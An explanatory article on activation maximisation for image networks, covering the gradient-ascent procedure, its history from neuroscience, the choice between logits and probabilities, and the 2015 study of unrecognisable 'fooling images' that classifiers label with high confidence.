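# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation in image networks, and the unrecognisable images they classify with high confidence

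## What is activation maximisation, and what is it meant to show?

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that makes a chosen part of it respond as strongly as possible. In an image network, the search produces an image, which people inspect for clues about what that part responds to. Researchers call both the image and the practice of making such images feature visualisation. The technique dates from 2009 and has since produced pictures of eyes, fur and wheels for parts deep inside image networks. Much the same search has also produced images that look to people like static or abstract patterns, but that a network labels as a lion or a starfish with near certainty.

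### How an image classifier works

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into a much shorter one, with one score for each class in a fixed set. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) demonstrates activation maximisation on CaffeNet, a classifier that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and scores 1,000 classes, including bell pepper and volcano. These classes come from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs that supplied the training data for most of the networks in this field.

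The computation runs through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. In many networks, this function just replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

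Most image networks in this literature are convolutional. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. The neurons in a layer that share a filter form a channel. A channel for horizontal edges would consist of many neurons, each responding to a horizontal edge at a different place in the image. *Learned Features*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, says that the first layers usually learn edges and simple textures, later layers learn more complex textures and patterns, and the last convolutional layers learn objects or parts of objects. Networks often contain millions of neurons, too many to inspect one by one, so people tend to study channels instead. Inception V1, which appears throughout this research under its other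 name, GoogLeNet, still has more than 5,000 channels. The word "unit" means the part being studied, whether a neuron, a channel or the output for a class.

The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ, the probability of the first class is

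P₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

This probability is the network's confidence in the class. Suppose a classifier with three classes, dog, cat and car, gives an image the logits 5, 2 and 1. The softmax turns these into roughly 94, 5 and 2 per cent. Adding ten to all three logits would not change these percentages, because confidence depends only on the differences between the logits. Confidence in "dog" can therefore be increased either by raising the dog logit or by lowering the others. Leaving the dog logit at 5 and lowering the others to −2 and −3 raises the confidence to 99.9 per cent without adding any evidence for a dog. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised logits to produce pictures of a class. They also tried maximising probabilities, but the resulting pictures were less distinct.

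### Changing the image instead of the weights

Training sets a network's weights. The training program feeds in a labelled photograph, measures how wrong the output is, and computes the gradient of that error with respect to the weights. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast some quantity changes as that number increases slightly. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many photographs without changing the photographs themselves.

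Activation maximisation keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the image instead. The program computes the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels. For CaffeNet, this gradient has 154,587 components, one for each number in the image. The program adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats both steps on the new image. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the same algorithm, backpropagation, is used to compute the gradients in training.

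In symbols, if f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when the input is the image x, the search is for

x* = argmax f(x),

where "argmax" means the input at which f is largest, as opposed to the largest value itself. The original definition, by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, adds a condition: x must have a fixed norm ρ, meaning that the squares of its pixel values must add up to ρ².

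A first-layer unit shows why some such limit is needed. Before its non-linear step, the unit computes a weighted sum, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant. Without a limit on x, this sum has no maximum, because doubling the contrast of any image with a positive w·x doubles w·x, and the doubling can be repeated indefinitely. If the norm of x is fixed at ρ, the largest possible value of w·x is ρ times the norm of w, reached when x is a positive multiple of w. The image that most activates a first-layer unit is therefore a scaled copy of the unit's own filter. There is no such formula for deeper units. Their activation is a complicated function of the pixels and may have many local maxima, so a search that only moves uphill can stop at one that is well below the highest.

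### From the cat's cortex to the computer

Neuroscientists were looking for x* long before it had that notation. They have traditionally described a sensory cell by its preferred stimulus, the sight or sound that makes it fire most, and for a long time they found it by trial, error and luck. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled how he and Torsten Wiesel found one in the late 1950s. They had spent three or four hours shining spots onto the retina of an anaesthetised cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, without success. Then, as they slid in a piece of glass with a black dot on it, the cell began firing rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

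Later experimenters automated the search. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, state the problem with the same formula, x* = argmax f(x), where f is now a living cell's firing rate. They trace the automatic version back to work on the frog's visual system, in which a program made random changes to the stimulus and then moved it in the direction that went with more firing. Foldiak (2001), in *Stimulus optimisation in primary visual cortex*, did this pixel by pixel for cells in a monkey's visual cortex, and quickly arrived at images that agreed with the cells' tuning as measured by conventional tests. Experimenters can only estimate a living cell's gradient from its noisy responses, whereas backpropagation computes the gradient exactly for an artificial network.

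Erhan and colleagues applied the search to artificial networks and named it activation maximisation. Their networks were small by later standards and had learned, without labels, from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or from 12-by-12 patches of natural photographs. They started with random pixels and followed the gradient to increase a unit's activation until it stopped rising much, rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. They tried nine random starts for each unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because such a function could have had many peaks. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes like half-formed digits, and some units in the photograph networks produced corners. An image made for one unit mostly did not activate the others.

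They also found that on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single image, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were simple. Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues nonetheless applied it to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Because that network had learned from labels, they knew which output corresponded to which class and could search for an image that strongly activated the output for a chosen class.

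Researchers still use the technique, on a widening range of targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity in terms of concepts, only a few of which are active at once. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) fitted a model that predicts human brain-scan responses from the activations of an image network, then searched for images that maximise the predicted response at a single point in the cortex.

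### Other ways to ask what a unit responds to

Instead of optimising an image, a researcher can run a large collection of photographs through the network, record a unit's activation for each, and keep those with the highest activations, commonly the top nine. These are the unit's dataset examples. Because they are photographs, people can recognise what is in them. The researcher can also look at photographs that produce middling or low activations, whereas optimisation generally produces only an extreme.

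The main weakness of example photographs is that each contains many things. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. More pictures may not settle this, because things that occur together in the world also appear together in photographs. Erhan and colleagues had already found it hard to decide how many images to keep and to work out what they had in common. A collection is also finite, so it may not contain the image that would activate a unit most. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, still treat the choice between searching a collection and optimisation as a trade-off. Searching can find examples that activate the unit only weakly, while optimisation can produce images that activate it strongly but look like nothing in nature.

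Attribution, unlike activation maximisation, starts from a given image and marks the parts that mattered for the network's response. Simonyan and colleagues introduced a simple form, the saliency map, in the same paper as their class pictures. To make a saliency map, the program computes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to a photograph's pixels once, and displays the size of the gradient at each pixel. Bright areas are those where a small change would alter the logit most, and they tend to coincide with the object. Activation maximisation instead uses the gradient to change an image step by step, and displays the final image. The resulting class picture, unlike a saliency map, is not tied to a particular photograph. Some older papers call attribution "feature visualization", which can mislead readers.

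### The claim about causes

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) make the best-known case for optimising images in *Feature Visualization*, which presents pictures from every layer of GoogLeNet. They argue that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". They illustrate this by showing a unit's dataset examples beside its optimised picture. The captions for three of these units are "Baseball—or stripes?", "Animal faces—or snouts?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?"

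Suppose a channel responds to a certain kind of stripe, which in the photograph collection occurs mostly on baseballs. The photographs that activate the channel most will all show baseballs, and anyone looking at them will conclude that it detects baseballs. A search that starts from random pixels doesn't use the photographs, so it doesn't pick up this association. It changes pixels only in ways that raise the activation, so if roundness and grass don't raise it, the stripes will appear without a round object or grass. Hubel and Wiesel had the same difficulty when their dot and the edge of the glass slide appeared together, and they had to adjust the slide to find out which one the cell responded to.

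This is a good argument for the plain search, but it weakens once constraints are added to make the pictures look natural. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this, placing the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to dataset examples and noting that stronger constraints increase the risk of letting misleading correlations back in. "Cause" also has a narrow meaning here. The optimised picture is evidence that stripes are enough to excite the channel in an artificial image. It doesn't establish whether stripes account for the channel's response to a photograph of a baseball, or whether a person looking at the picture would draw the right conclusion. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give the example of telling a unit that responds to an eye from one that responds to a whole dog's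 face, and they test the causal claim with human participants.

### Pictures and nonsense

All of this depends on the search producing an image that a person can interpret, which it often does not. Nguyen and colleagues started from random pixels, maximised CaffeNet's output for "bell pepper" with no limits on the image, and got fine-grained coloured noise, which the network classified as a bell pepper. Simonyan and colleagues had earlier added little more than a penalty on large pixel values and obtained images in which aspects of the class are visible. A search that starts from a photograph of a school bus can end at an adversarial example, an image that looks almost the same but that the network labels an ostrich. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented images that people could not recognise at all but to which networks assigned a class with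 99.99 per cent confidence.

In every case, the method is to choose a unit in a trained network and search for an image x that makes the unit's activation, f(x), large. The image doesn't have to look like anything to a person. The search judges images only by f(x), so the noise and the recognisable pepper are both good answers.

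## How is an image optimised to excite a neuron or a class?

The search is a short loop, and a program runs it as follows.

1. Choose a unit in a trained network and an image x to start from, usually random noise or an average of many photographs.
2. Run x forward through the network and read off the unit's activation, f(x).
3. Work backwards from the unit to the pixels to find the gradient ∇f(x), which holds one slope for every number in the image.
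4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η∇f(x).
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop when the activation passes a chosen threshold, stops rising much, or has had a set number of steps.

Step 3 makes the search practical because backpropagation gets all the slopes from one backward pass. It calculates how the activation depends on the layer just below the unit, combines that with how that layer depends on the one below it, and so on down to the pixels. The program could instead estimate each slope by slightly changing one number in the image and running the network again, but for CaffeNet that would take 154,587 runs for a single update.

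η is the step size. The gradient describes the slope only at the current image, so a very large step can make the result worse, while very small steps make the search slow. Researchers choose η by trial and error. Erhan and colleagues found that one value worked for all the units in a layer, but Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey that different networks, especially those of different depths, often need different settings.

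In *SALVE*, an image optimised to activate a "golf ball" feature starts as noise, then shows vague circular shapes, and finally objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

### An example with two pixels

For an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, a unit with weights 3 and 4 has the activation f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Gradient ascent from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 adds (0.3, 0.4) to the image and 2.5 to the activation at every step. With no limit on contrast, the activation keeps growing indefinitely.

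Now subtract a penalty of half the sum of the squared pixel values, so that the program maximises

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²).

The gradient becomes (3 − x₁, 4 − x₂), which shrinks as the image approaches (3, 4) and is zero when it gets there.

| Steps | Image, no penalty | Activation | Image, with penalty | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (0.57, 0.76) | 4.75 |
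| 10 | (3, 4) | 25 | (1.95, 2.61) | 16.3 |
| 50 | (15, 20) | 125 | (2.98, 3.98) | 24.9 |
| 1,000 | (300, 400) | 2,500 | (3, 4) | 25 |

If the step size is too large, the search may never converge. With η = 2 in this example, the penalised search jumps from (0, 0) to (6, 8) and back forever.

This is called an L2 penalty. Each penalised step multiplies the image by 0.9 and then adds a tenth of the weights, and many programs implement the penalty this way, by fading the image slightly at every step. Nguyen and colleagues did so in their 2014 paper, subtracting the average ImageNet photograph and multiplying what was left by 0.99 each time. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) interprets the penalty statistically, as an assumption that images follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on the average image. That is a very weak description of photographs, since it doesn't include how neighbouring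 pixels are related.

For this simple unit, the penalty limits the contrast but does not change the pattern, as the pixels keep their 3:4 ratio throughout. Other limits can change the pattern. If each pixel must instead stay between 0 and 1, the search ends at (1, 1), a uniform image. Erhan and colleagues tried a limit of this kind on their digit networks and got worse results, so they let pixel values fall outside the range of the training images.

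### Why the starting image matters

The two-pixel search has a single peak, so it ends at (3, 4) wherever it starts, but the search for a deeper unit can have many peaks. Suppose a unit responds to whichever of two patterns is stronger, so that f(x) is the larger of 3x₁ and 4x₂, with the same penalty as before. A search that starts at (1, 0.1) climbs to (3, 0), where the activation is 9, and stays there. The image (0, 4) gives an activation of 16, but gradient ascent can't get there from (3, 0) because every path first lowers the activation minus the penalty. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) reaches (0, 4).

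Real class outputs behave somewhat like this. A classifier must give the label "bell pepper" to red peppers and green ones, and "grocery store" to a shopfront and a row of produce. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) started each search from the average of 15 similar training photographs instead of from noise. Different groups of photographs produced peppers of different colours for the same output.

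Sources disagree on how much the result depends on the random noise the search starts from. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says the results depend heavily on the initial image. In their 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet photograph plus noise with a standard deviation of only 1/255 of the pixel range, and different draws of this noise led to different local maxima. Yet their 2019 survey reports that searches from different random images often converge to similar results, as Erhan and colleagues had found with their small networks. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as similar, because two pictures can show the same texture but differ in their details.

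Running several searches takes little compute, and a pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to be an accident of the starting noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating diffusion models, reports one such pattern. The images that most activated one feature had no obvious subject in common, but optimisation from different random starts repeatedly produced diagonal compositions.

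### Neurons, channels and whole layers

So far f(x) has been the activation of one unit, but it can be any number that the program can differentiate with respect to the pixels. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices of f, called objectives: a neuron, a channel, a layer, a logit and a class probability.

A single neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. In early layers this area is small, and the gradient is zero for pixels outside it, so the search changes only one patch. To optimise a channel, the program maximises the sum or average of the activations of all its neurons. Using the sum instead of the average changes the size of the steps but not the location of the peaks. With either objective, the search can produce the preferred pattern anywhere in the image, and the picture often fills with copies of it. Olah and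 colleagues used the channel objective for most of their pictures.

Researchers also maximise combinations of units. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activations of the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction. The 2019 survey suggests raising the output for "impala" while lowering the output for "hartebeest", a similar-looking antelope, to show how a network distinguishes the two. The quantity being maximised can also come from a second model. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) joins a video network to a model that predicts brain responses, and maximises the predicted response of a face-selective area. The resulting stimulus produced a predicted response about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats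 the stimulus as a face in any everyday sense.

DeepDream, which made these images famous in 2015, excites a whole layer by maximising the sum of its squared activations. The slope of a² is 2a, so a neuron with an activation of 5 has five times as much influence on the next step as a neuron with an activation of 1. Whatever the layer already responds to most strongly therefore grows fastest.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, usually started from a photograph. If a cloud slightly resembled a bird, the first steps made it more birdlike, which raised the activations of bird-related neurons and strengthened the effect in later steps, until a detailed bird appeared. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. Optimising for lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while optimising for higher ones added whole objects. The results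 also depended on the training photographs, so a network trained mostly on animals produced animals in the clouds. These pictures suggest what kind of thing a layer responds to, but they are a poor guide to any single neuron, because thousands of neurons contribute at once and the photograph affects which are most active at the start.

### Class images from a large classifier

Simonyan and colleagues made the first well-known class images from a large classifier and, to their knowledge, the first from a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network's first guess was wrong for 39.7 per cent of validation images, and its top five guesses were all wrong for 17.7 per cent. Because the network's outputs were labelled, the researchers already knew which neuron corresponded to each class. Le and colleagues had earlier applied the method to a network trained without labels, and needed a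 separate set of labelled images to find the neuron for a class.

The objective was the same as in the two-pixel example, with a logit in place of the weighted sum:

S(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S(x) is the logit of the chosen class, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network had learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so an input of all zeros stood for that average. Simonyan and colleagues started the search there, and added the average image back at the end to display the result.

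The pictures were recognisable, but they looked nothing like photographs. Each one combined several aspects of a class, and *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gives ostrich heads without bodies as an example of the fragments that such methods repeat across an image. The objective explains much of this, because adding a second head can raise the ostrich logit just as strengthening the first can, and nothing in the formula limits the picture to one bird. The L2 penalty also favours repetition, because it grows with the square of the contrast. Two heads at half contrast incur half the penalty of one head at full contrast, and if the logit rises in proportion to contrast, they raise it by the same amount.

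Class images can still reveal something about a network. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for "dumbbell", all of them included a muscular arm. They suggested that the network might never have been trained on an image of a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

### Logits or probabilities

Simonyan and colleagues preferred to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability also rises when the logits of other classes fall. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.67. Lowering the other two logits by 1 each raises that probability to about 0.84, even though the first class's logit is still 2.

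| Change | Logits | Confidence in target |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% |
| Raise the target by 3 | (5, 1, 0) | 97.6% |
| Lower both rivals by 3 | (2, −2, −3) | 97.6% |

Raising the target's logit increases its probability by as much as lowering all the other logits by the same amount. At logits of (2, 1, 0), with the target first, the slope of the target's probability is 0.22 with respect to its own logit, and −0.16 and −0.06 with respect to the others. For any set of logits, the negative slopes add up to the same size as the positive one, so removing evidence for other classes counts for as much in the gradient as adding evidence for the target. The logit objective depends only on the target's logit.

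Olah and colleagues agree that optimising logits gives better-looking pictures, but suggest that part of the reason may be that the softmax function is hard to optimise through. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* shows how that could happen. The gradient of a probability contains the probability as a multiplier. If a network starts by giving 1,000 classes equal probability, the multiplier is 0.001 and the search barely moves. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the multiplier without moving the maximum.

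Slow optimisation does not seem to be the problem, because using the logarithm should fix it, and Olah and colleagues found an equivalent trick no better than using the raw probabilities. A high probability is also not always hard to reach. Nguyen and colleagues maximised it directly in 2014 and quickly passed 99.99 per cent. The problem may instead arise once the probability is close to 1. The slopes of the probability and its logarithm are then both close to zero, so the search adds almost nothing more to the picture, whereas a logit can keep rising.

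*Plug & Play Generative Networks* nonetheless recommends log-probabilities and reports that they work well. *DAM* (2024), which generates 3D point clouds instead of images, compared all three options. Logits scored 1.05, probabilities 1.13 and log-probabilities 1.78 on a measure of how representative and varied the results were, where the minimum is 1. But only 61.5 per cent of the log-probability searches succeeded, against at least 99 per cent for the others. Both projects used a model trained on real data to keep their searches close to realistic examples. Olah and colleagues also say that such a model can fix the problem with probabilities. Without one, logits remain the safer choice.

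Optimising a logit also has a drawback, because the image may not be specific to the class. According to the 2019 survey, an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output strongly too. Some of the "grocery store" images in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* were so full of fruit that the network gave "custard apple" or "fig" a higher probability than "grocery store".

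### The same loop on current networks

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the procedure to three convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They kept the update rule in step 4 and ran every search for 1,000 iterations. The main changes since 2013 are that the program adjusts the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, and randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each forward pass.

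A vision transformer has no convolutional channels, so the method needs a substitute. The network cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer updates every token using information from all the others. Zhu and Cangelosi pick one position in the list, such as the hundredth number, and combine its values across all the tokens. Like a channel, this measures one type of response across the whole image.

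For class outputs, they maximised logits, for the same reason as Simonyan and colleagues. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wing textures for "monarch butterfly" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple". MobileNet's pictures contained many small copies of the insects, while the transformer's were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. MobileNet's early layers produced edges and fine textures, its middle layers produced honeycombs and grids, and its later layers produced fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.

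Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that larger models tend to have more abstract representations, which are harder to interpret, but four networks are too few to show this. The largest, with about 86 million parameters against MobileNet's 4.2 million, is also the only transformer, so the effects of size and design can't be separated. Weaker optimisation could also blur the images, and they say that the search gets harder as models grow.

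The paper also uses gradient ascent to make adversarial examples, but it starts from a photograph of a ladybug and limits the changes much more tightly. Each step raises the logit for "monarch butterfly", with a penalty that keeps the changes smooth. The program then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.01 for ResNet50V2 and 0.05 for the transformer. After 30 steps, the networks classified the image as a monarch butterfly, although it still looked like the original ladybug.

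## What did the 2015 study of fooling images find?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a search guided by a network's confidence would produce recognisable pictures of each class, but it mostly produced static and abstract patterns. They posted their paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in December 2014 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2015. Researchers still use the paper's term for such results, "fooling images".

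The study tested two publicly available, pre-trained networks. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, had a top prediction that was wrong for 42.6 per cent of test photographs. LeNet, a much smaller network for recognising handwritten digits, was trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images and misclassified less than 1 per cent of digits.

Nguyen and colleagues made images by evolving pixels, by evolving small pattern-generating networks called CPPNs, and by gradient ascent, the loop described in the previous section. Evolution makes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the network's confidence, so it needs no gradient.

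### Evolving images for every class at once

The obvious approach would be to run a separate search for each class. The study instead used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in general form. For ImageNet, the program keeps an archive of 1,000 "champions", one for each class. The champion for "bagel" is whichever image has so far received the highest confidence for "bagel". After filling the archive from random images, the program repeats these steps:

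1. Pick one champion at random.
2. Copy it and change the copy at random.
3. Run the copy through the network and read off its confidence for all 1,000 classes.
4. Compare the copy with every champion. Wherever the copy has the higher confidence, it becomes the new champion for that class.

Suppose the "bagel" champion has a confidence of 40 per cent and the "pretzel" champion 5 per cent. A changed copy of the bagel image gets 30 per cent for "bagel" and 9 per cent for "pretzel". A search for bagels alone would discard this copy, but MAP-Elites makes it the new pretzel champion, and later changes can build on it. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching". It lets the search escape local maxima, because an image that has stopped improving for one class may be a good start for another.

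Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time, so MAP-Elites made the experiment more efficient but was not the reason the networks were fooled.

### Pixels and CPPNs

The effect of random changes depends on how the program stores the image. The pixel version, or direct encoding, stores every pixel separately. An image for AlexNet was 256 by 256 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for hue, saturation and brightness, or 196,608 numbers in total. These numbers were random at the start. In each copy, every number at first had a 10 per cent chance of changing, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations. Because the numbers changed independently, the procedure did not favour matching neighbouring pixels, and the results look like television static.

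A CPPN, or compositional pattern-producing network, is a small network that takes a pixel's position (x, y) as input and computes that pixel's colour. The program runs it once for every position to draw the image. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve, and these functions produce regular patterns. If the brightness is exp(−x²), with x = 0 in the middle of the image, the left and right halves mirror each other. If the brightness depends on sin(y), the image has bands that repeat from top to bottom.

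Mutation changes a CPPN's weights, functions and connections, so one small change can widen every band in the picture at once. The CPPNs started with no intermediate nodes and gained them over time, so the search produced simple patterns before complicated ones.

There was good reason to expect recognisable pictures from CPPNs, because people had already bred some on a website called PicBreeder. Visitors saw 15 images and chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), the vast majority of images that CPPNs can produce are uninterpretable blobs, yet PicBreeder's users found thousands of interesting ones. When Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these through an ImageNet network, its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. CPPNs can therefore produce images that both people and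 networks recognise, but it was unclear whether a search guided by the network alone would find them.

### Results on handwritten digits

Every run that evolved pixels took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for each digit, an image that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99 per cent. The images were black-and-white static and looked nothing like handwriting.

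CPPN images reached the same median in the same number of generations. They contained more strokes and other regular shapes, but people still could not read them as digits. Some patterns recurred across 50 separate runs. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for "3" and "8" were often similar, perhaps because a 3 joined to its mirror image makes an 8. The evolved images therefore contained parts that help to tell one digit from another, without the rest of the digit.

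### Results on ImageNet

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small and it might have fitted those examples too closely. AlexNet, which had learned from over 20 times as many images, was much harder to fool with the pixel search, but not with the CPPN search.

| Network | Evolved images | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
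| LeNet (digits) | CPPNs | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPNs | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even the pixel search produced images of static that AlexNet assigned to 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99 per cent confidence. The CPPN search found high-confidence images for most classes, and AlexNet's confidence in many of these images was above 99.99 per cent.

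The median for pixels was low because the search was too short. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) rewrote the experiments from scratch. With the original settings, the medians on AlexNet were 25.89 per cent for pixels and 90.81 per cent for CPPNs, close to the 2015 figures. The original pixel search had tested about 8,000 images per class. When Gupta and colleagues allowed 50,000, the pixel median rose to 99.91 per cent, slightly above the 99.15 per cent that CPPNs reached with the same limit.

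The 2015 mutation settings may also have limited the pixel search. The mutation rate halved every 1,000 generations, so after generation 15,000 a copy differed from its parent, on average, in fewer than one of its 196,608 numbers, and the last quarter of the run can't have added much. A longer run would have taken a lot of computing time in 2015. According to GitHub's *Fooling Code*, a copy of the study's program, the digit experiments took about five minutes on an ordinary computer, but 5,000 generations for ImageNet took about four days on 128 processor cores. Gupta and colleagues repeated the CPPN experiment in under three hours on one type of modern graphics processor.

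Gradient ascent quickly raised the network's confidence above 99.99 per cent. The images it produced for 20 example classes were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both types of evolved image. When Nguyen and colleagues added an L2 penalty, the images became easier to recognise and the average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6 per cent.

### Are these confidences high for AlexNet?

The 88 per cent confidence can be compared with AlexNet's confidence on real photographs. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports the network's confidence in its top label for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The median was 60.3 per cent overall, 86.7 per cent for photographs the network classified correctly and 33.7 per cent for those it got wrong.

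AlexNet therefore labelled the typical CPPN image with about as much confidence as a photograph it classified correctly, and with far more than one it misclassified. A rule meant to catch such images by rejecting every label below 86.7 per cent confidence would discard half of the correctly classified photographs and still accept at least half of the CPPN images.

The CPPN images in this comparison were the best of about two million candidates, whereas the photographs hadn't been selected for high confidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AlexNet generally gives abstract patterns high confidence scores. The study does show that, for most classes, a simple search can find unrecognisable images that the network classifies with high confidence. The experiments didn't address how often a network would come across such an image by chance.

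### What the CPPN images contain

Many of the CPPN images make some sense once one knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the evolved images only needed features that distinguish the class from the other 999, not a whole object.

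Images for related classes from the same run tended to look alike, partly because they often shared an ancestor. One run produced similar images for three types of lizard, and did the same for three breeds of toy dog. Another run would produce a different pattern for the same lizards. Nguyen and colleagues had thought evolution might produce nearly the same image for all 1,000 classes, since other researchers had already shown that an invisible change to an image could switch a network's label. Instead the images varied, which is evidence that the patterns have some connection to their classes.

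Many of the images repeat one element. To test whether this was only a by-product of CPPNs, which produce repetition easily, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the edited images through the network. In many cases the confidence fell slightly, which means the extra copies had been raising it.

They infer from this that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than how the parts of an object fit together. A real fox has one pair of ears, so a network that had learned a fox's overall structure ought to become less confident when an image contains many pairs. The inference is plausible and fits the repeated ostrich heads in earlier class pictures, but it is weaker for classes such as computer keyboards, where real photographs are also full of repeated elements.

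### Why dogs and cats were harder

The CPPN search did badly on classes 157 to 286, which are dogs and cats. ImageNet has far more classes for these animals than for cars, for example. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results, which could both be true.

AlexNet may have been harder to fool with dogs and cats because it was trained on so many images of them that it learned them better. If so, larger training sets should make networks harder to fool. Another possible explanation is that the softmax function divides probability among similar classes. An image that looks equally like ten breeds of dog, and like nothing else, can get at most 10 per cent for each. To get 99 per cent for "Japanese spaniel" against even one close rival, such as "Blenheim spaniel", an image needs a logit 4.6 higher than the rival's. On this explanation, the network may be just as likely to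 mistake an abstract pattern for a dog, but the search can't find a pattern that suits only one breed.

A later experiment gives the competition explanation some support. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve three-dimensional objects and also had trouble with specific breeds. They added broader categories to the archive, such as "dog", and scored each one by adding up the confidences of its classes. This raised the average confidence across the original classes. But they did not report the effect on dogs separately, and the search still often got stuck on single breeds, so the amount of training data may matter too.

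### Do the images fool other networks?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether fooling images exploit only the accidents of one network's training, in which case they should fail on any other network. They used two networks with the same design and training data, differing only in their random starting weights. They evolved 1,000 CPPN images on each network and ran them through the other. On average, the two networks gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the ImageNet images and 46.0 per cent of the digit images.

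They also compared two different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet on 17.3 per cent of the images evolved on AlexNet. Random choice among the 1,000 labels would produce a match on 0.1 per cent of images.

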